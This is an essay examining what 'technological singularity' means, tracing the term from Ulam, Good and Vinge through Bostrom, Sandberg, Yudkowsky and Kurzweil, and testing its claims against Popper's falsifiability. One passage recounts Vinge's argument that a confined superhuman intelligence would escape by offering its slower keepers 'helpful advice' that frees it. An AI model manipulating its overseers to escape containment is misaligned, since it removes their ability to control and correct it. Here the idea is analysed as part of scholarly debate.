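# The Technological Singularity: What the Term Means, and Whether It Is a Theory, a Prediction or a Label

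## Singularities in mathematics and physics, and the difference between a label, a theory and a prediction

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive events. In the best-known version, from a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, nobody living before that point can predict what society will be like after it. Some writers treat the singularity as a theory of how machine intelligence will grow. Others attach a date to it and treat it as a prediction, and some sceptics think it is only a label for something nobody has yet described. The difference matters because events can disprove a theory or a prediction but not a label.

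The word "singularity" had a technical use in mathematics and physics before anyone applied it to society, and some of the confusion about its social meaning comes from that earlier use.

### Singularities in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is f(x) = 1/x. The function equals 1 when x is 1, 10 when x is 0.1, and 1,000 when x is 0.001. On the negative side, it equals −10 when x is −0.1 and −1,000 when x is −0.001. At x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Infinity is not one of the function's values, and 1/x rises without limit as x approaches zero from the positive side but falls without limit from the negative side, so it is imprecise to say, as people sometimes do, that 1/x "is infinite" at zero.

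A function can have a singularity without becoming large. The absolute value of x (x without its minus sign, if it has one) is 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there and so no single slope. Mathematicians count the corner as a singularity too. Steep growth alone does not produce a singularity. The exponential function 2^x passes a million when x reaches 20, but it has a definite value at every x. An exponential curve of computing power therefore contains no singularity in the mathematical sense, although hyperbolic growth, whose percentage rate rises with size, does lead to one.

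### The centre of a black hole and its edge

Singularities appear in physics when a formula like 1/x describes something real. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential around a point mass depends on one divided by the distance from it, so the formula gives no answer at zero distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), nobody seriously believes that this singularity, or the similar one for point electrons in classical electromagnetism, corresponds to anything in nature. Physicists take such behaviour as a sign that the theory does not apply under those conditions.

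Singularities in black holes are more disputed. A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light. One forms when matter collapses into a small enough space. The Sun would have to shrink to a radius of about three kilometres, and the Earth to a little under one centimetre. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the matter then keeps collapsing without limit until it reaches a singularity at the centre, where the equations no longer give meaningful values for density or the curvature of spacetime. Physicists have no agreed definition of this singularity. The most widely accepted one is based, roughly, on paths through spacetime that end after a finite time for someone falling along them.

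Many physicists attribute singularities to a flaw in general relativity and hope that a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics will give sensible values where general relativity gives none. Others accept singularities as a surprising but real feature of spacetime. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* says astronomers do not yet know whether a black hole's singularity is a physical structure or purely mathematical.

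The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no signal can reach an outside observer. A person falling through it would notice nothing there, and she could not detect the crossing by any measurement made on the spot. Suppose she flashes a lamp at each tick of her watch. A distant observer receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never sees her cross, while for her the watch keeps normal time. Unlike at the singularity, the equations of general relativity still work at the horizon. Physicists can therefore calculate what happens to her just inside it, but they cannot check the answer from outside because no signal gets out.

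The kind of breakdown found at the centre of a black hole could, at least in theory, occur without a horizon around it. Such a "naked" singularity would be visible to the rest of the universe. The physicist Roger Penrose conjectured in 1969 that no realistic process produces one. Physicists have since found counterexamples to several versions of the conjecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and the question remains open.

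### What the metaphor borrows

Writers on the technological singularity draw analogies with both the centre and the horizon of a black hole, sometimes within a page. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a paper for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) says that IQ scores would become meaningless for minds far more intelligent than ours, much as density becomes meaningless at the centre of a black hole. Eden also compares the break in history to the horizon, because people before the break cannot foresee what comes after it, just as nobody outside a black hole can see in.

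These comparisons support different claims. "Our models fail" fits the centre of a black hole, where the theory itself breaks down. At the horizon the theory still works and only observations are missing, which fits "we cannot see past it". The horizon comparison is more popular, but it gives weaker support to the claim that forecasting is hopeless. Forecasters never have observations from the future, yet they predict next year's tides and harvests, with varying success, because they have models of them. The conclusion that nobody can forecast society after a certain date also requires the models to fail, which is the claim about the centre.

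Many physicists take the breakdown of general relativity at the centre of a black hole as a sign that they need a better theory, not that no theory could ever cover the case. The physics therefore illustrates two kinds of ignorance but gives no argument that either applies to human history. Any such argument would have to come from facts about minds and societies.

### Three terms from AI

Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation better than the last at making the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good called a rapid rise in machine intelligence through recursive self-improvement an "intelligence explosion".

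Each of these could happen without the others. AI systems might improve AI systems with smaller gains each time, so that the process fades out without an explosion. Researchers might also reach superintelligence slowly, through many decades of ordinary work. In *The Singularity*, however, the philosopher David Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for one thing, a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. That definition doesn't address whether anyone can foresee the results, which was the main point for Vinge.

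### Labels, theories and predictions

The discovery of Neptune shows the difference between a label, a theory and a prediction. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's mechanics. Adams and Leverrier independently assumed that Newton was right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and they calculated where that planet had to be. Galle looked in that position from the Berlin observatory and found it. Newton's mechanics is the theory, the claim that a planet was at that position was the prediction, and the name "Neptune" is the label.

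A label is a name for a thing or a supposed thing. It can be useful or misleading, but it cannot be false. If Galle had found no planet, the prediction would have failed, and the name would have had nothing to refer to.

A theory here means a description of a mechanism in terms of defined quantities, so that testable consequences follow from it. Much writing about the singularity uses the word loosely, as people do in conversation, for any hunch. A prediction is a statement about a future observation, specific enough that events could show it to be wrong. It may come from a theory, as the prediction of Neptune's position did, or from a guess. A lucky guess is still a correct prediction, but it gives little reason to trust the next one.

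The philosopher Karl Popper called a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The law of conservation of energy is falsifiable because it rules out perpetual motion machines. One working machine would refute the law, though no number of failed machines would prove it. Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry between refutation and proof.

Popper (1957) recounts in *Science* that he came to this idea in Vienna in 1919, by comparing Einstein's theory with that of the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, so stars near the Sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night, and the absence of a shift would have refuted the theory. But Popper could think of no behaviour that Adler's theory of inferiority feelings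 would not fit. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another died trying to save a child, an Adlerian could say that the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. The theory's admirers saw this as a strength, but Popper saw it as a weakness, because a good theory "forbids certain things to happen". He similarly criticised soothsayers for wording their prophecies so vaguely that the prophecies can hardly fail.

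A falsifiable claim can be true, and Popper thought that some unfalsifiable ideas had value. He allowed that Adler and Freud had seen some things correctly. His test is also harder to apply to whole theories than to single statements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, scientists whose prediction fails can either revise the theory or reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a related criticism by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or supposed that something was hiding the planet. That seems right, and it means that a failed forecast about AI would seldom be enough to refute the theory behind it.

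### Conditional and unconditional predictions

A conditional prediction has the form "if A happens, B will happen", while an unconditional one is simply that B will happen. Popper thought that the natural sciences mostly make conditional predictions and that people misunderstand how scientists arrive at unconditional ones. For example, the laws of motion imply that if the Sun, Earth and Moon have certain positions and speeds now, the Moon will cover the Sun at a certain hour. Astronomers can predict the eclipse unconditionally only once they have also observed that the bodies do have those positions and speeds.

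This works over long periods because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human society has neither property, so Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically make long-range unconditional forecasts of history. He reached the same conclusion by a separate argument about future knowledge. Critics have replied that he never showed laws of social development to be impossible. He also warned, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, against treating a trend as a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so anyone who extends a line on a graph assumes that those conditions will hold.

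The distinction also helps explain why a forecast failed. Suppose someone argues that progress will speed up sharply if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, that they will be able to do it within five years, and that a sharp speed-up will therefore come within five years. If it does not come, either the systems could not do the work, or they could and it made little difference. In the first case, the conditional claim has not been tested, because its condition was never met.

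### Four sentences

Much of what people say about the singularity resembles one of four sentences.

"The Singularity" is a label when it is used as a name for the arrival of superintelligence. Nobody can refute a choice of name, but people can object that it is a bad one, for instance because it suggests black holes and therefore a hidden future. A person can accept the name without believing that superintelligence will arrive.

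A theory that AI speeds up progress by improving AI needs a mechanism, and "because machines are clever" is not enough. A usable theory would specify how to measure progress, how much of the research AI systems do, and how much faster the work should then go. For example, it might hold that handing half of the research to AI systems shortens the time between one improvement and the next by at least a third. This claim is conditional and includes no date, but a laboratory that handed over half of its research and saw no change would have evidence against it.

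"This will happen by 2030" is an unconditional prediction with a date. Without the date, it could come true but could never fail, because there would always be more time. The word "this" also needs a definite meaning. If it means superintelligence, as defined above, two honest people might look at the same machine at the end of 2030 and disagree about whether it exceeds the best human minds "far" enough, or in "nearly every" task. They would need to agree beforehand on what would settle the matter, as Popper asked of anyone who claims to be testing a theory. A failure in 2030 would not refute the previous example sentence, since AI may speed up progress without doing so by any particular year.

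"Nobody can say what follows" is much harder to classify. It sounds like a prediction, but about forecasters rather than machines. Taken literally, it is false, because anyone can say that energy will still be conserved. The speaker presumably means something narrower, such as that nobody can forecast how people will live, work or govern themselves. A successful forecast would count against that narrower claim, but if enough people guess, some will be right by luck. A fair test would need forecasts recorded before the event and a rule for telling skill from luck, and the claim includes neither.

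The claim that people cannot foresee the outcome could also be the conclusion of a theory, if there is some reason why lesser minds cannot anticipate greater ones. In that case, the speaker needs to explain the mechanism. Or the speaker may mean the claim as a definition, so that if people turn out to have foreseen the outcome, what happened was not the Singularity. No event could then contradict the claim, and the term would be a label. The wording doesn't show which of these a speaker means.

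## Where the term came from: von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity", the theory that machines could design better machines, and the claim that nobody can foresee the result came from different texts. The word appeared in 1958, in a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1965 I. J. Good explained how machines might improve machines, without using the word. Vernor Vinge combined the word with this theory in writings from 1983 to 1993 and added the claim about foresight. Later writers often attribute all three to the earlier texts.

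### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In a single sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that the acceleration "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

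The words "as we know them" limit the claim considerably. After farming spread, hunter-gatherers' affairs could not continue as they had known them, but human affairs went on. Ulam also wrote only that the acceleration gives the "appearance" of approaching a singularity. He did not mention machines more intelligent than people, and his sentence does not rule out predicting what the new way of life would be like.

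The sentence before it, on the value of science, describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract research and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The "human affairs" in the next sentence may therefore include what people find interesting as well as how they work and govern themselves, though Ulam does not say so.

Ulam described what the conversation was about but didn't say which of the two men used the word. Vinge was more definite in his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam also gave no date for the conversation. In a December 1957 letter held in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study, he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline. He still had time to revise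 it, but readers can't assume that the sentence records the exact words.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, the function's values come as close as you like to every complex number, which could be read as a hint of unpredictability. Ulam did draw on complex analysis a page later, when he compared von Neumann's way of projecting history forward to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and Ulam never said he meant it technically.

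On the same page, Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of history, possibly because of game theory.

Later accounts add details that Ulam did not report. Miessler, in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, writes that von Neumann, with only vacuum tubes and punch cards to go on, "still saw the horizon", though Ulam mentioned no horizon. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) defines the singularity as the arrival of a general AI that surpasses human intelligence, with consequences that humans cannot predict, and then names von Neumann as the first to use "singularity"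 in a technological context. It dates this use to 1957, the year von Neumann died, but Ulam did not supply that date. Vinge read Ulam's sentence more carefully and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a superhuman machine came from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

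The first step of Good's argument nearly follows from his definition. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it should be able to design something better than itself. But Good compared the machine with any one man, and large machines are usually the work of many people. A machine might be cleverer than each of its designers and still do worse than all of them working together.

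Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow also depends on the size of the improvements. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good described a mechanism, which Ulam's sentence lacks, but the passage includes no measure of ability or rate of improvement. Without them, it's hard to say what observation would count against his claim.

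Good was more cautious about whether people would benefit. The ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He did not suggest in the passage that the future after it cannot be foreseen, and he described some of that future himself.

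Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In his view, people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

### Vinge before 1993

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote fiction. He first ran into the limits of foresight while writing stories. Early in his career he tried to publish one about a human with superhuman intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story.

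Vinge wrote about the theme as non-fiction in a short opinion column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The main passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history will then reach "a kind of singularity". Vinge described this as a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding.

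Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, where general relativity fails, rather than to the event horizon. This suits a claim about understanding, though his word "impenetrable" sounds more like a description of the horizon. An editor's introduction to *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of Vinge's 1993 essay, describes a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognisable.

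Vinge's 1983 passage uses the word "singularity" and describes greater-than-human intelligence and a limit on our understanding, but it does not include Good's mechanism or specify that the greater intelligence would be a machine. In the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes the passage, interprets "intelligences greater than our own" as superintelligent AI, and says that the proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement. That is a fair account of what Vinge argued ten years later, but the 1983 passage would be just as true if surgeons produced a few people of superhuman intelligence who never built anything more intelligent than themselves.

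Writers disagree about when Vinge first used the full phrase "technological singularity". Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, gives the *Omni* page as the first use in the modern technological sense, but the passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has only "singularity". Lara and colleagues date the full phrase to 1988 and say that Vinge had referred to the concept before. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the dictionary also cites, Vinge remembered using the phrase on a panel in 1982. Both dates could be right if 1982 refers to speech and 1988 to print, though the earlier one depends on Vinge's memory of the panel nearly two decades later.

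Some accounts contain clear mistakes. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* column to January 1993, ten years late, which makes it look like a preview of the symposium essay of that March. The entry also gives the essay's title as "What is the Singularity?", which is the heading of the essay's opening section.

Broderick (2012) complains that writers such as Chalmers often deny Vinge his due priority by citing the conversation between Ulam and von Neumann. The wording of the texts supports Broderick. Ulam used the word "singularity" before Vinge did, and Good had already described a self-improving machine, but neither used the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

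In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge wrote about the singularity without describing it. His characters spend the crucial years inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stands still, and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. The novel leaves the cause open, but the SF Encyclopedia treats what they skipped as an implied Singularity. In a short afterword, Vinge said it seemed very unlikely that a real singularity would be a clean vanishing of the human race.

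### The argument of 1993

Vinge made his fullest case in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium under the sponsorship of NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He began with the claim that technology would soon create entities of greater than human intelligence, and he saw four ways for this to happen:

- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
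- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since one could fail and others might still work. But he also said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. A stall in hardware would therefore set back all three, so the four routes justify less confidence than four independent ones would.

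Vinge thought that improving people with computers, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was "much easier" than building AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He did not think AI was the most likely route to the Singularity. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His Singularity could therefore arrive without an independent thinking machine, a possibility that Lara and colleagues' definition would rule out.

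Vinge argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. This is Good's mechanism, with a shrinking interval between generations. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that entities running such simulations at much higher speeds would enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

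Vinge then moved from speed to the limits of foresight. He called the event a singularity because people would then have to discard their "old models" and live under "a new reality". This doesn't follow from faster progress alone. Acceleration gives people less time to correct their models, but something else has to make the models wrong. Vinge relied on the gulf between animals and humans for that, and he was frank about how little he could infer from it. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" when imagining the world a month or two after the event.

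Vinge nevertheless made many guesses about what to expect, which suggests he did not believe that nothing could be said. Before the singularity, he expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, causing true technological unemployment, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Afterwards, humans might become physically extinct, or minds of roughly human ability might do narrow jobs inside larger systems, some with a one-sided dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

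Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop held by the company Thinking Machines, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed. In that case, the hardware of the day could be up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. The result would be very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". This would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Still, he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because the advantages of automation are so great that a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

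Vinge's concept differs from the one in Ulam's sentence in its emphasis on superhuman intelligence. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. By this definition, ordinary technological acceleration is not enough, however fast it is. But later in the same essay he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. If a laboratory built one superhuman mind that failed to produce a better one, there would be superhumanity without a runaway, and it is unclear from the essay whether Vinge would call that a Singularity.

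### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman intelligence. He compared it to you being confined to your home, with only limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your time takes about 32 seconds of theirs. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity", one of two kinds of superhuman intelligence he distinguished. He expected a weakly superhuman entity to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

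Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be, but he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would produce any human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". He evidently thought not, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better.

Only the strong kind of superhumanity supports Vinge's 1983 statement that the world will pass beyond human understanding. A weakly superhuman entity has thoughts that a person could also have, given enough time. People might not keep up with it, but they could follow its reasoning afterwards, as a student can follow a proof that took someone else a lifetime. The dog comparison makes it plausible that speed cannot turn one kind of mind into another, but it doesn't establish that there is a kind of mind that exceeds ours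 as ours exceeds a dog's.

Vinge believed that superhumanity could be strong as well as weak, and that many speculations about superintelligence went wrong by imagining only the weak kind. He thought the "best guesses" about the world after the Singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity, and he tried this himself with the idea of immortality. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown far enough, with the person it had been.

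### The science-fiction writers' wall

Vinge came closest to offering evidence for a limit on foresight when he described his own profession. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said they could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to the era after humans, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. He had already written in the *Omni* column that the singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

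In a version of the essay from the early 2000s, Vinge added that science-fiction writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them away from the plot. The bobbles in *Marooned in Realtime* are one such trick. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet had its singularity, and that portraying one realistically was one of the main problems of writing modern space opera.

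This is testimony from someone who knew the work well, but it is one man's account of his colleagues, not a survey of them. Vinge also cited a novel that did depict such a change, Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, first published in 1983, in which a biological change transforms humanity very quickly. Novelists also need more detail than forecasters do. A novel about superhuman minds has to include what they say to each other, while an economist forecasting their electricity consumption could leave that out. The difficulty of writing the novel is therefore weak evidence that the economist must fail.

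### Two texts of the essay

At least two texts of Vinge's 1993 essay are in circulation. Both carry a note that he presented the original at the symposium and that a slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Only the longer text opens with an abstract. The shorter one, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is probably the magazine version because it shares its title with a reposted copy of the magazine article, although a bibliographic entry gives that article the longer title, *The coming technological Singularity*.

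The argument is the same in both, including the four routes, the remark about superhumanity and the distinction between weak and strong. The wording often differs:

| Subject | Longer text | Shorter text |
|---|---|---|
| What the change throws away | "all the previous rules", from "the human point of view" | "all the human rules" |
| Grounds for expecting superhuman intelligence | "Based largely on this trend" in hardware | "Based on this trend" |
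| What the prisoner comes up with | "helpful advice" that would set him free | "a way to escape" |
| Predictions of technological unemployment | "we are seeing" them come true | "we will see" them come true |

Most of these changes look like ordinary magazine editing, but some make Vinge sound more certain. The longer text has "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" of a change comparable to the rise of human life, where the shorter has only "We are on the edge". The shorter text also lacks several asides, including a reference to Bear's picture of the major changes happening within hours, a passage on Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, and Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them.

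The larger differences are between Vinge's statements on different occasions. In 1983 he wrote that the world "will pass far beyond our understanding". In both 1993 texts he wrote, much more mildly, that the Singularity "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown". In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he called his vision "very narrow", only the claim that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to smarter ones, yet he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The claim that the Singularity may be a surprise is almost impossible to disprove, because any outcome might surprise someone. If anyone had good grounds for even one correct forecast about life after the Singularity, the claim that it is completely unknowable would be false.

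## The separate claims made under one word

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" could mean at least three things. One is extremely fast technological progress, which he called verticality. Another is the arrival of superintelligence. The third is unpredictability, a point beyond which people cannot know what the future will be like. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all.

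Bostrom asked whether a singularity would have occurred if progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but some people had forecast the results quite well. One could answer no, or answer yes and say that Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, and no further fact about the machines would answer it. But the choice matters, because the good forecasts count against Vinge only if unpredictability is a separate claim and not part of the definition. Bostrom preferred to treat unpredictability as a separate claim, partly because he doubted that it was true.

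Each claim also has its own chance of being true. Someone might give extremely fast progress a 50% chance, superintelligence a 60% chance if progress is that fast, and unpredictability a 30% chance if both of those happen. The chance of all three together is then 9%. Conclusive evidence of fast progress would raise it only to 18%, so a person who believes Vinge's whole picture on that evidence alone has accepted the other two claims without evidence for them.

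### Other ways to divide the idea

At about the same time, the researcher Anders Sandberg distinguished three varieties of singularity. In a "transcension", people or their successors turn into something completely different and unknowable, for instance by moving their minds into computers. At an "inflexion point", progress reaches its highest speed and begins to slow down. At a "prediction horizon", or wall, events become so strange that people can't predict or understand much about them.

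A transcension is a change in what exists, while a prediction horizon is only a limit on what people can foresee. A medieval peasant could have predicted very little about the year 2000, but he might still have come to understand the people who lived then. Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous version of the idea because many people ended discussions of it by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. He compared this to closing a question with "It is the Will of God".

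The inflexion point is unlike the other claims. In a later paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg illustrates it with an equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = r(K − X)X. X′ is the speed at which knowledge grows, X is how much people know, K is the most that anyone could know, and r is a constant that scales the speed. With K at 100 and r at 1, the speed is 900 when X is 10, 2,500 when X is 50, and 900 again when X is 90. Progress is therefore fastest when people know half of what there is to know. People who use "singularity" for this halfway point expect progress to slow down after it, while those who use the word for Good's intelligence explosion expect progress to speed up.

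Sandberg lists nine meanings in that paper. One is progress that becomes infinite at a finite date. Few people, if any, find this plausible, but he thinks the word "singularity" has led many to ignore the whole idea because they assume it depends on a mathematical infinity. Two other meanings are a crisis that a society reaches by becoming too complex and interconnected, and a shift to a new form of organisation, in which humanity might become part of a larger organism. Neither of these requires a machine more intelligent than a person. Sandberg adds that a singularity might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, at the speed of computers or over historical periods.

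Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sorted believers in the Singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion. Each school makes a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are, respectively, that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself, that minds better than ours would create a future stranger than most science fiction, and that such minds could go on improving themselves. Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported each other.

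He thought the strong claims tended to contradict each other:

- In the strong version of Accelerating Change, technology follows such smooth curves that people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
- In the strong version of Event Horizon, the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind will do requires being at least as smart.
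- In the strong version of Intelligence Explosion, each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits.

Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon schools. Under Intelligence Explosion, the trend would break because much faster minds would be doing the research. Under Event Horizon, nobody could predict where the trend would lead. These two schools also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky doesn't say so explicitly. Intelligence Explosion's claim that intelligence will rise until it meets physical limits is itself a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds.

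Yudkowsky's list slightly oversimplifies who made which claim. He names Vinge only under Event Horizon, but Vinge also described a runaway process in which minds create better minds.

Eden later concluded that the careful accounts share three elements, which are acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. These work as a checklist, but a claim of acceleration must also specify what is accelerating. The writers in Eden's survey variously measure intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and the flow of energy. Computing power per dollar could double every year even while the economy grew by only 3%.

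Eden explains discontinuity as a turning point in history combined with an inability to foresee what lies beyond it. But a turning point can be entirely foreseeable. For example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single morning in 1967, after the authorities had spent years informing the public.

Whether the physicist Eric Chaisson believes in the singularity depends on how it is defined. According to Eden, he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by the rate at which energy flows through each unit of their mass. He treats superintelligence as the next leap in a very long process and sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to call it more important than earlier ones. Eden presents this as a powerful argument against the singularity, but someone who defined the singularity as the arrival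 of superintelligence would count Chaisson as a believer.

An earlier version of Eden's formula left out superintelligence because its authors thought it was implied. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, uses that version, in which some quantity grows at an accelerating rate and the growth leads to a discontinuity in human history. Read literally, this definition would include a boom in goods made by robots with little intelligence, if the boom changed society enough.

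Bostrom later avoided the ambiguity of the word "singularity" by limiting what his book *Superintelligence* was about. In its opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, he wrote that the book did not concern the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under that word.

### Kurzweil's exponential trends

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account after Vinge's, and he starts from acceleration. In Sandberg's summary of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. Kurzweil counts both biology and technology as evolutionary processes. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself then grows exponentially. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches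 its limit, and a new one replaces it.

Critics of exponential forecasts often object that every method runs out. Kurzweil agrees, but his forecast depends on a new method replacing the old one each time. Past replacements are some evidence for future ones, but they don't make the trend a law in Popper's sense.

Kurzweil's curve grows faster than an ordinary exponential curve, but neither contains a mathematical singularity, so his formula does not mark any year as the turning point. He puts the turning point in 2045, by which time he expects people to have expanded their intelligence a millionfold.

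According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, he expects that by the end of this decade the data people leave online will be used to simulate particular individuals ever more realistically, including their memories and personalities. In the 2030s, tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries. In the 2040s and 2050s, people would use nanotechnology, which works at the scale of molecules, to make their bodies stronger and tougher than is naturally possible.

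According to Mediafax, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a point after which technology advances so fast that it is hard to imagine what follows. This is a much weaker claim than Vinge's, that what follows is "completely unknowable", and Kurzweil goes on to describe the 2050s. If his description came true, it would refute Vinge's claim. Kurzweil has largely dropped the idea of unpredictability but kept the word "singularity", which Vinge chose to express it.

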